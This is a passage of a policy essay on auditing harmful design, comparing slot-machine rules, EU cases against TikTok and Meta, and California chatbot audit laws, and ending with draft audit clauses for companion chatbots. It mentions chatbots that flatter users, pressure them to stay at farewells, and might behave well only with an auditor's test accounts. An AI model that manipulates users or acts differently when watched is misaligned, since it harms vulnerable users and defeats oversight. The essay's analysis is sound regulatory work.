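Both games pay the jackpot equally often, but the second produces about four times as many near misses. A laboratory that applied the clause literally would calculate from the reels that this near miss should occur once in 146 spins, observe that it does, and pass the game. The maker has built the near misses into the mathematics, so they occur as often as the mathematics predicts, and the clause becomes another test of whether the game conforms to its specification.

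It could still catch some deception, such as an animation that shows a jackpot symbol creeping past the payline when the reel has no such symbol at that point. The draft also bans substitute losing displays like Universal's.

A laboratory that took GLI's aims seriously would probably pass the second game. The draft lets outcomes follow weighted tables, the first purpose it lists is "To eliminate subjective criteria", and GLI leaves public policy to each regulator. But a regulator could read the draft more strictly and argue that the game misleads players even though its display matches its mathematics, because GLI presents near misses as one example of misleading design and says that its list is not complete.

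Another clause forbids games from encouraging players to chase losses, reinvest winnings, increase bets, or continue after indicating that they want to stop. The draft does not define "encourage". Britain has a similar rule, which the Gambling Commission explains in *RTS 14*, part of its technical standards. A feature breaks the rule if one could reasonably expect it to make such behavior more likely. One example is offering a free game to a customer who has chosen to leave.

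A laboratory could test that example by leaving a game many times and recording what appears on the screen, much as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps. Deciding whether a near miss encourages people to chase losses would be harder, because researchers still disagree about how near misses affect play.

In its summary of the draft, GLI says it separated technical requirements, which laboratories can certify, from internal controls, which auditors can examine. The clause on chasing losses is among the technical requirements, so GLI expects laboratories to certify something that requires judgment, despite its aim of removing subjective criteria. The draft's section on fairness has no equivalent of Britain's rule against celebrating losses.

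### Britain's rules for online slots

In October 2021 the Gambling Commission introduced new design rules for online slots. A game must last at least 2.5 seconds before the next can begin, and the player has to press the button again each time. The rules ban features that speed up the result, such as "turbo" and "slam stop". They also ban autoplay, which let a game keep betting without further action by the player. The current rule, as quoted by the law firm Harris Hagan, requires a customer "to commit to each game cycle individually". Operators must also display a player's total wins or losses and the time played in each session.

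At one spin every 2.5 seconds, a player can make 1,440 bets an hour. If each bet is £1 and the game pays back 95 percent, the expected loss is £72. The speed limit does not cap this loss, because a player can bet more on each spin. The UK government's *A maximum stake limit for online slots games in Great Britain* sets out a limit of £5 a spin for adults aged 25 and over and £2 for those aged 18 to 24. At the same payback percentage, the two limits together cap the expected loss at £360 an hour for the older group and £144 for the younger group.

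Britain also has a rule against losses disguised as wins. A game may not celebrate a return that doesn't exceed the total stake. A laboratory can force a range of results and check which sounds and animations follow. Britain's pass-or-fail testing therefore covers sound and animation, which Nevada mostly leaves out.

The Gambling Commission extended this rule to all online casino games in January 2025. Its *Summer 2023 consultation* explains some of the rule's limits. The rule does not apply to what a live croupier says, although operators admitted that croupiers sometimes congratulate players without knowing whether they have made a profit. Operators do not have to redevelop a game that has only one sound. A game may also briefly show the winning lines and play a short sound to indicate the result.

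A maker could respond by replacing many of the disguised losses with very small wins. A return of £1.05 on a £1 bet is a real win, so the game is allowed to celebrate it. This would be less misleading, but players would still hear frequent celebrations while losing money over the session.

### Results of the British rules

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of Online Games Design changes* (2023) reports some evidence that people played less intensively after the rules took effect. The regulator found no sign that players had made up for slower spins by betting more, and no evidence of a significant loss of enjoyment. It used data on play and surveys, including a quarterly online survey of about 2,000 adults.

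CMS Law-Now's *Gambling Commission evaluates online games design changes* (2023), a law firm's summary, gives the main figures. The last row of this table is the product of the two rows above it.

| Measure | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average sessions a month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Share of sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Sessions longer than an hour, each month | About 2.54 million | About 2.70 million |

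The share of long sessions fell, but their number seems to have risen by about 6 percent because people played many more sessions. A regulator who cares about total harm should look at the number as well as the share.

The figures on bets are more encouraging. Six months after the change, the number of spins with stakes above £2 had fallen by more than 165 million, and the number above £100 had more than halved. Players' awareness of how much time and money they spent was already high and mostly did not change. CMS Law-Now is inconsistent on binge gambling, reporting in one place that it decreased and in another that it remained stable.

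The evaluation compared play before and after the rules, with no similar group of players who kept the old games. Britain was also lifting its pandemic restrictions, which could have changed how people gambled. Because several rules began on the same day, the results can't show how much the ban on celebrating losses contributed. Lewis Silkin's *A prime slot* (2023) reports the regulator's warning that later changes would become increasingly difficult to attribute to the rules.

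Vixio's *UK Slot Design Limits Questionable, Says Panel* (2022) reports that some stakeholders in the British gambling industry thought the slot design rules had done little to limit harm but might have made games more fun. The rules began as proposals from an industry working group led by Playtech, a gambling software company, and later became stricter.

Quarterly figures from 2026, when the stake limits also applied, show a similar contrast between individual sessions and overall totals. The Gambling Commission reports that, compared with a year earlier, the average session fell from 136 spins to 124 and players' average loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82. The number of sessions longer than an hour fell by 12 percent. But operators' revenue from slots (stakes minus winnings) rose by 12 percent to £773 million, and the number of spins rose by 7 percent to 25.1 billion.

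Some operators had changed how they measure sessions, so the session figures are less reliable than the totals. Active accounts also grew by 6 percent to 4.8 million a month, which explains only part of the increase in revenue. Dividing revenue by accounts gives an average loss of about £54 per account a month, up from about £51. One person may have several accounts, so these are not losses per person.

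Losses might have grown faster without the rules. Still, a limit on a game's features can make each session less intense while the industry takes more money from players overall. A laboratory that certifies compliance with the spin limit would not notice this, because it tests only individual games.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act became law in 2022. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the IET's *EU accuses TikTok of addictive design that may breach digital rules*, the Act requires companies to deal with "systemic risks", including harm to minors, effects on mental health and disrupted sleep, though it does not directly ban addictive design. Three of its articles contain most of the requirements on these risks.

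Article 34 requires a platform to assess the risks that arise from its design, its algorithms and the way people use it. It must do so at least once a year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires the platform to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks, which may include changes to the interface or to the recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees.

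Article 37 requires the platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, including those to assess and mitigate risks, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes. The platform then has a month to set out how it will make them, or to justify not doing so. It must also publish the audit report.

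This audit has a much wider scope than a slot machine test or a New York hiring audit. It examines the design of the whole service for harm to people and society. But the Act sets no maximum for how long people may spend on a platform or how often they may open it. The auditor has to judge whether the company looked for the right risks and whether its measures work, and two competent auditors could disagree about both.

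### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties on the largest platforms. On 6 February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act. It criticised infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) sets out two main failures.

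In its risk assessment, TikTok had not adequately examined how these features could harm its users. In particular, it had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Its mitigation measures also did not seem to work. Users could easily dismiss the screen time reminders, and parental controls required time and skill from parents. The European Commission thought TikTok needed to change its basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective breaks.

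TikTok called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge it, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. The maximum fine is 6 percent of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. Stokel-Walker cites a reported 2025 sales target of $186 billion, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion.

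In July, the European Commission found that the designs of Meta's Facebook and Instagram violated the Act, according to Moon's *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal* (2026). The Commission wants Meta to remove the features concerned, Euronews reports in *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

The European Commission made a further preliminary finding against TikTok on 6 November. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes what the Commission calls rabbit holes: the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends. This is harmless if the videos are about cooking, but it may damage the mental health of someone who keeps watching videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit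 Holes?*, explains that the Commission based the finding on Articles 34 and 35 and that the finding has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

Rabbit holes result from what the system as a whole is built to do, rather than any single feature. Each recommendation may be a reasonable guess at what the user wants, and each video may be acceptable by itself. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that a European Commission official told journalists the investigation was "addressing a business model" built mainly on user engagement. Officials also said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommendation system of a major social media platform. Of the regulators described here, the Commission has come closest to judging a system-level objective.

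All these findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. In its final decision, the European Commission could still abandon its view of what counts as an adequate assessment, or a court could reject that view.

### Whether the audits found the problem first

The cases suggest that a whole-system duty can reach harmful design, but they do not show that the compulsory audits did. In February, the European Commission listed the evidence behind its finding on TikTok: the company's risk assessments, internal data and documents, its answers to requests for information, scientific research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioral addiction. The list does not mention the audits.

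The evidence does not settle whether the auditors of TikTok, Instagram or Facebook criticised addictive design before the European Commission did. The list may be incomplete, and an audit report could have prompted some of the requests for information. Platforms must publish their audit reports, so researchers can check by comparing each auditor's opinions on Articles 34 and 35 with the later findings about the same platform.

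The human rights organisation Amnesty International had noticed the rabbit holes earlier, in studies from 2023 and 2025. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, describes how the studies documented that TikTok's feed can lead children who engage with mental health videos toward depressive and suicidal content. TikTok had also identified some of the issues in its risk assessments. But according to Martin, European Commission investigators found that it had not analysed them properly or introduced suitable safeguards.

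If the investigators are right, TikTok's main weakness was its response once the risk had been identified. An auditor who checked only that TikTok had a process for listing risks could have given a favorable opinion, and Power warned about this kind of audit. A better audit would have to test whether the safeguards changed what users did, for example by comparing how long minors used the app at night before and after TikTok introduced the safeguards.

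### Feature limits against whole-system duties

Feature limits have the advantage of certainty. A maker can check before launch whether a game meets Britain's spin limit or Ontario's cap, and two laboratories should reach the same answer. A regulator can stop a product that fails before anyone uses it. By contrast, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding on rabbit holes about three years after Amnesty's first study, and people used the feed throughout that time.

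The main weakness of a feature limit is that somebody has to identify the feature first. Ontario's rule covers a technique that makers were already using in the 1980s. A ban on autoplay would not prevent a rabbit hole, because a user can fall into one by choosing every video. A generous limit may also protect the design it was supposed to restrict. A maker can truthfully say that its reels comply with Ontario's cap on near misses even if they show a jackpot symbol next to the payline ten times as often as on it.

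A whole-system duty can cover features that lawmakers did not foresee, and a company cannot escape it with a small technical change. But companies and auditors can argue much more about what its wording requires. The company writes the first account of its own risks and pays the auditor, so the duty depends heavily on a regulator that can demand internal data and understand it. The European Commission can demand data and threaten a large fine. A gambling laboratory can do neither, and a private AI auditor has only the access that its client allows.

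Regulators can use both general and specific rules. Britain's standard combines a general ban on encouraging people to chase losses with precise limits on speed and celebrations. The European Commission started from a general duty and then asked TikTok to change particular features. Dittmer argues that meaningful reform will require binding design rules, which would spare regulators from making the same case against each company.

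A whole-system duty may be most useful for finding out which features need limits and which figures companies should have to report. TikTok could count the minutes minors spend on its app after midnight about as easily as a laboratory counts the blanks on a slot machine reel, but a regulator would still have to decide what the limit should be.

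## How an AI audit mandate could be written

California has come closest to testing whether a better mandate would bring harmful design within the scope of an AI audit. In 2025 its legislators drafted a limit on chatbots rewarding users the way slot machines do, with an outside audit attached, but then deleted both. In 2026 they passed a stricter law for children that restored the audit but not the limit on rewards.

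### The drafts of SB 243

SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. According to the draft summaries reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), the first version required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving minors rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", or from encouraging them to use it more. It also required regular third-party audits. Later drafts extended the limit on rewards to users of all ages and required operators to publish a summary of each audit.

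The limit describes a slot machine almost exactly, since a player never knows whether the next win will take one spin or fifty. Amendments in the State Assembly removed both the limit and the audits. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, self-reporting replaced the audits, and some supporters stopped supporting the bill because of the amendments.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) lists the bill's opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, technology trade groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. It doesn't explain why the Assembly made these cuts. EFF argued that the limit on rewards restricted speech, so the state would need a compelling reason for it and would have to draft it narrowly. EFF also doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify a rule for all users, especially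 adults. That objection applied less to the first draft, which covered only minors.

A reward is also harder to define for a chatbot than for a slot machine, whose prizes are listed in its paytable. A chatbot's reward could be a virtual gift or an unusually warm reply, and any good conversation is somewhat unpredictable.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of SB 243 in October 2025. Operators must tell users that a chatbot is not human if users might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. A chatbot that handed out rewards like a slot machine could comply with all of these requirements.

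### Adam's Law

Newsom also vetoed a 2025 bill that would have kept children away from any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that he promised to develop another bill the following year. He signed that bill, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026.

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reprints the text of the law, which from July 2027 requires an operator that admits children to limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day, and to turn off push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, or using "excessive praise or flattery" out of proportion to the context. For children, the law covers both the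 sycophancy of the GPT-4o update and the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues found.

Adam's Law requires a less ambitious audit than these rules do. The auditor reports whether the operator "has established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law, and documents the testing of its safeguards. The law does not expressly require the auditor to test the chatbot. Michael Power's criticism of audits that check systems of control applies here too.

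Chatbots already on the market do not need an audit until January 2029, and operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. A California Legislature analysis cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide, and many of their makers are probably below that threshold.

Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. CalMatters (2026) shows that one would have imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of serious harm to a minor. Auditors would have sent their reports directly to the state's Attorney General, who at one stage would also have published an annual report on them. Under the final law, the operator sends the Attorney General its own summary of the audit. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential.

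Adam's Law addresses harmful design mainly through direct limits, enforceable through lawsuits. Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, and children who suffer actual harm can sue over most of the design rules. The audit may help enforce these limits, but without them it would have done little about design.

The protections have gaps even for children. The risk assessment covers severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child", so an operator might argue that an unusually vulnerable child doesn't count. Adults get almost none of the protections. Eichen and Leong (2026) note in *Adam's Law* that an operator that identifies and excludes minors only has to check ages and explain how it does so.

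### Frontier AI laws and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers, as Nolan (2025) reports in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*. Developers with revenue above $500 million have to disclose more, including a risk management framework that they write themselves. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required third-party audits. New York followed California with a similar law, the RAISE Act. Neither law covers emotional dependence or other social effects.

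The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban could apply directly to harmful design, and it applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. However, a company that accidentally trained its chatbot to flatter users could argue that the flattery was not purposeful.

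The Act also requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, but in many cases the maker may do it without an outside body. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the relevant high-risk requirements while it completes standards and guidance. Companion chatbots were not on the Act's original list of high-risk uses. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers of the most powerful ones to assess harmful manipulation, but it mainly covers manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers rather than one person's dependence on a chatbot.

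| Law | Outside check | What is checked |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | None | Not applicable |
| Adam's Law | Every two years, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots | The operator's child safety policies and controls |
| SB 53 | None required | Not applicable |
| SB 813 (California, 2026) | Voluntary | Controls needed to comply with state law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only for some systems | The Act's technical and management requirements |

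None of these laws requires an outsider to find out what a chatbot was trained to maximise or how it affects its users. Anyone drafting such a mandate would have to settle several questions.

### Who sets the scope

If the maker sets the scope of an audit, it can leave out the worst part of its product. A legislature can prevent this by listing what every audit must cover, but it will be slow to update the list. A regulator or standards board can act faster. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would write standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would cost money and need staff who could earn more at an AI company.

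Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as problems emerge. The main objection is that a company could not know in advance what it had to do to pass. A mandate could meet this objection by letting auditors add subjects but not remove any. Findings on the added subjects would appear in the report but would not affect whether the company passed.

The wording of a definition can matter as much as who writes it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows a late change to the bill's definition of an AI audit. Under an earlier draft, an auditor would have assessed whether a system "meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements". The final law refers to "internal controls, processes, or systems", so an auditor can complete an audit without determining whether the product is safe.

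### The maker's objectives and success metrics

An audit can check whether a product meets its maker's objective without assessing whether the objective is a good one. Ragnedda and Ruiu give the example of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It competently predicted how much each patient would cost, but cost was a poor substitute for how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with similar illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A measure closer to medical need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

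Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that audits include a "power test" with four questions:

- Who defined the problem, and which alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
- Who receives the benefits, and who bears the errors?
- Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

They agree that auditors should not decide public policy, but argue that a system's objective is already a policy choice and that treating it as a fixed technical specification "merely shields it from scrutiny". This is a good answer to the objection that auditors lack authority, because the test only requires auditors to identify who made the choice and why.

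However, a product can't fail the power test unless somebody adds a standard to it. Ragnedda and Ruiu also think the test is most justified for systems that affect areas such as jobs, health care and welfare, and companion chatbots may not be among those systems.

For chatbots, the most useful version would be a signed statement of what the company rewards in training and which figures it considers before a launch. Companies will object that this reveals trade secrets, so the full statement could go to the auditor and a summary to the public. Because companies may also write something bland about helping people, a mandate should require the figures that managers saw before recent launches, which an auditor can compare with internal records. In OpenAI's case, an accurate statement would have listed thumbs-up ratings as both a training reward and a measure of success, and an auditor could have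 recognised the problem from that alone.

### Access to training signals, experiments and usage data

Adam's Law entitles auditors to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for their work. That work is to check policies and controls, so an operator could argue that training rewards and A/B test results are unnecessary. A better clause would list them explicitly, along with system prompts and statistics on how long and how late at night people use the product.

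Concerns about secrecy can be managed. Adam's Law lets an operator restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive material with only part of the audit team, or using AI to summarise it. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and with the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

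Users' privacy is a harder problem, since people tell companion chatbots things they would not tell a friend. An auditor can learn a lot from totals and averages. If that isn't enough, the auditor could write an analysis for the company to run on its own servers and watch the company run it. Some questions can only be answered by reading real conversations, and for those a mandate should require users' consent or the removal of identifying details. Either would make the sample less complete.

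### Checks after release

Under Adam's Law, an operator needs a new audit before a substantial modification only if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. This rule would probably not have required an audit of an update like the one to GPT-4o, because OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good. A safer trigger would be any change to the training rewards, or a sharp change in how people use the product.

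Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. This would cost more than a single audit. A company that updates its model every few weeks might rarely have a fully up-to-date certificate, but the certificate's status would accurately reflect what anyone knew about the product.

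The main objection to measuring outcomes is that they have many causes, including how lonely users already were. Companies can address this by comparing randomly chosen groups of users, as they already do when testing new features.

### Exclusions and advertising

A list of exclusions is easy to print, yet published evaluations often leave out important context. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for reporting that context. An audit card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, it also gives the reasons for the auditors' choices, their assumptions and the limitations of the results.

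Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI from 2023 to 2025. On each subject, they gave a report 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 |
| Method | 1.15 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
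| Selection and payment of auditors | 0.15 |

Seventeen of the 20 reports had no information on how the auditors were chosen or paid. Many of the reports came from developers, who may have considered this irrelevant, but the outside evaluators also scored zero on it.

The scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report could earn full marks for review by admitting that nobody had reviewed it and giving a reason. Similarly, a company could use an audit card to describe a very narrow audit completely and honestly. That would be better than HireVue's announcement, but it would still leave the product unexamined.

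Long lists of exclusions may also go unread, and an auditor can never list everything. A regulator should instead write a short list of the harms users would expect an audit to cover, such as emotional dependence or bad medical advice, and the auditor would mark each as examined or not examined. The regulator should first test the wording on ordinary users, as Australia's Productivity Commission recommended for slot machines.

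The mandate could also require the same list in advertising. A company that mentions its audit would have to show the list equally prominently, and could not call the product "certified safe" based on a narrower test. Adam's Law requires operators to publish a high-level summary of the audit, but has no such rule on exclusions. SB 813 addresses only the state's own reputation, by declaring that California does not endorse any AI system.

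### Legal protection for audited products

Legislators can encourage companies to accept voluntary audits by protecting them from lawsuits. SB 813 began as a bill of this kind. Its 2025 version would have let California's Attorney General license private organisations to certify AI products. If a certified product injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defense, defeating the claim by proving that the product was certified, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

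The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) sets out the case against this. Immunity makes companies less careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. Applicants for a licence would have audited their own independence from the AI industry, and the Attorney General could not have changed their plans. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, considered itself one of the few bodies qualified to become a certifier. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, both opposed the bill.

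A narrow scope would have made the immunity worse, because an organisation could tailor its plan to one part of the AI market and the bill did not limit its certificates to that part. As worded, the bill could have let a certificate based mainly on tests for cyberattacks defeat a claim about a chatbot that encouraged a suicide.

The next draft weakened the defense to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. The law Newsom signed in September 2026 contains neither the defense nor the presumption. It makes an audit under the new standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The audit could help the company, but it could also hurt it if, for example, the auditor had warned about the problem. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with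 standards for their independence.

The final wording of SB 813 is a reasonable compromise, but a judge could still give a certificate too much weight, as may have happened with DNA software in US v. Anderson. Legislators could reduce this risk by adding that an audit is relevant only to harms the auditor examined. The safe harbors that Brundage and colleagues recommend would make it less risky for auditors to take on difficult subjects but leave careless auditors liable.

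### A clause for companion chatbots

Suppose a legislature starts with this clause:

> Before releasing a companion chatbot, an operator shall obtain an independent auditor's certificate that the chatbot (a) tells users it is an AI, (b) refers users to a crisis service in at least 99 percent of test conversations about suicide, and (c) stores conversations securely.

These requirements are worthwhile, and an auditor can test all of them. An app could pass even if its developer had trained it to maximise the number of days on which users come back. When someone says goodbye, the app might hint that it has one more thing to tell them. It might also send a new picture of its character after a random number of messages, so users keep chatting to get the next one. The auditor would have no reason to test either feature, and the certificate would be accurate.

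A second draft could add the following:

> (d) After a user clearly says goodbye, the chatbot shall not tempt or pressure the user to stay.
>
> (e) The operator shall not give users gifts, points, pictures or other extra content at unpredictable intervals.
>
> (f) The operator shall keep a randomly chosen group of users on a version without features meant to bring people back. Every three months it shall report the share of users in each group who chat for more than four hours a day. If the share is significantly higher with the features, the operator shall remove them or justify them to the regulator.
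>
> (g) The operator shall publish, beside the result, a list of the harms that the auditor did not examine.

To test the feature limit in (d), an auditor could send 300 farewells from different accounts and fail the app if more than three replies break the rule. An app that breaks the rule in 3 percent of replies would have a 2 percent chance of passing. One that breaks it in 1 percent would pass about 65 percent of the time, so the test allows for occasional mistakes. Based on the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, Replika would almost certainly fail.

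The outcome measure in (f) needs a lot of users. Suppose that 2.5 percent of people with the features chat for more than four hours a day, compared with 2 percent of those without them. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975 ÷ 10,000 + 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 10,000) = 0.0041, or 0.41 percentage points

The difference of 0.5 points is larger than this margin, so it is statistically significant. With 1,000 people in each group the margin would be 1.3 points, so a small company could not tell the difference from chance. Four hours is also an arbitrary threshold. Some heavy users may be practising a language, so (f) lets the operator justify the features.

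The imaginary app would fail the second draft, but other apps could still pass. A developer could replace the pictures with unpredictable affection, which (e) does not cover and which is hard to count. The developer could also aim to keep people just under four hours. Someone who chats for 40 minutes a day and gradually stops seeing friends would not appear in the figures.

The second draft could also miss harm to a vulnerable minority. If the features doubled heavy use from 10 to 20 percent among the most vulnerable 2 percent of users, the overall share would rise by only 0.2 points. That increase would be within the margin of error with 10,000 people in each group but should be detectable with 100,000. The farewell test might also miss this harm if the chatbot behaves well with the auditor's accounts and badly only with people who seem lonely.

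The comparison in (f) also measures only what differs between the two versions. If the underlying model flatters both groups, the comparison could show no difference. The auditor would need a separate test to detect sycophancy. Without one, the operator would have to list sycophancy under (g) as a harm that nobody had examined.
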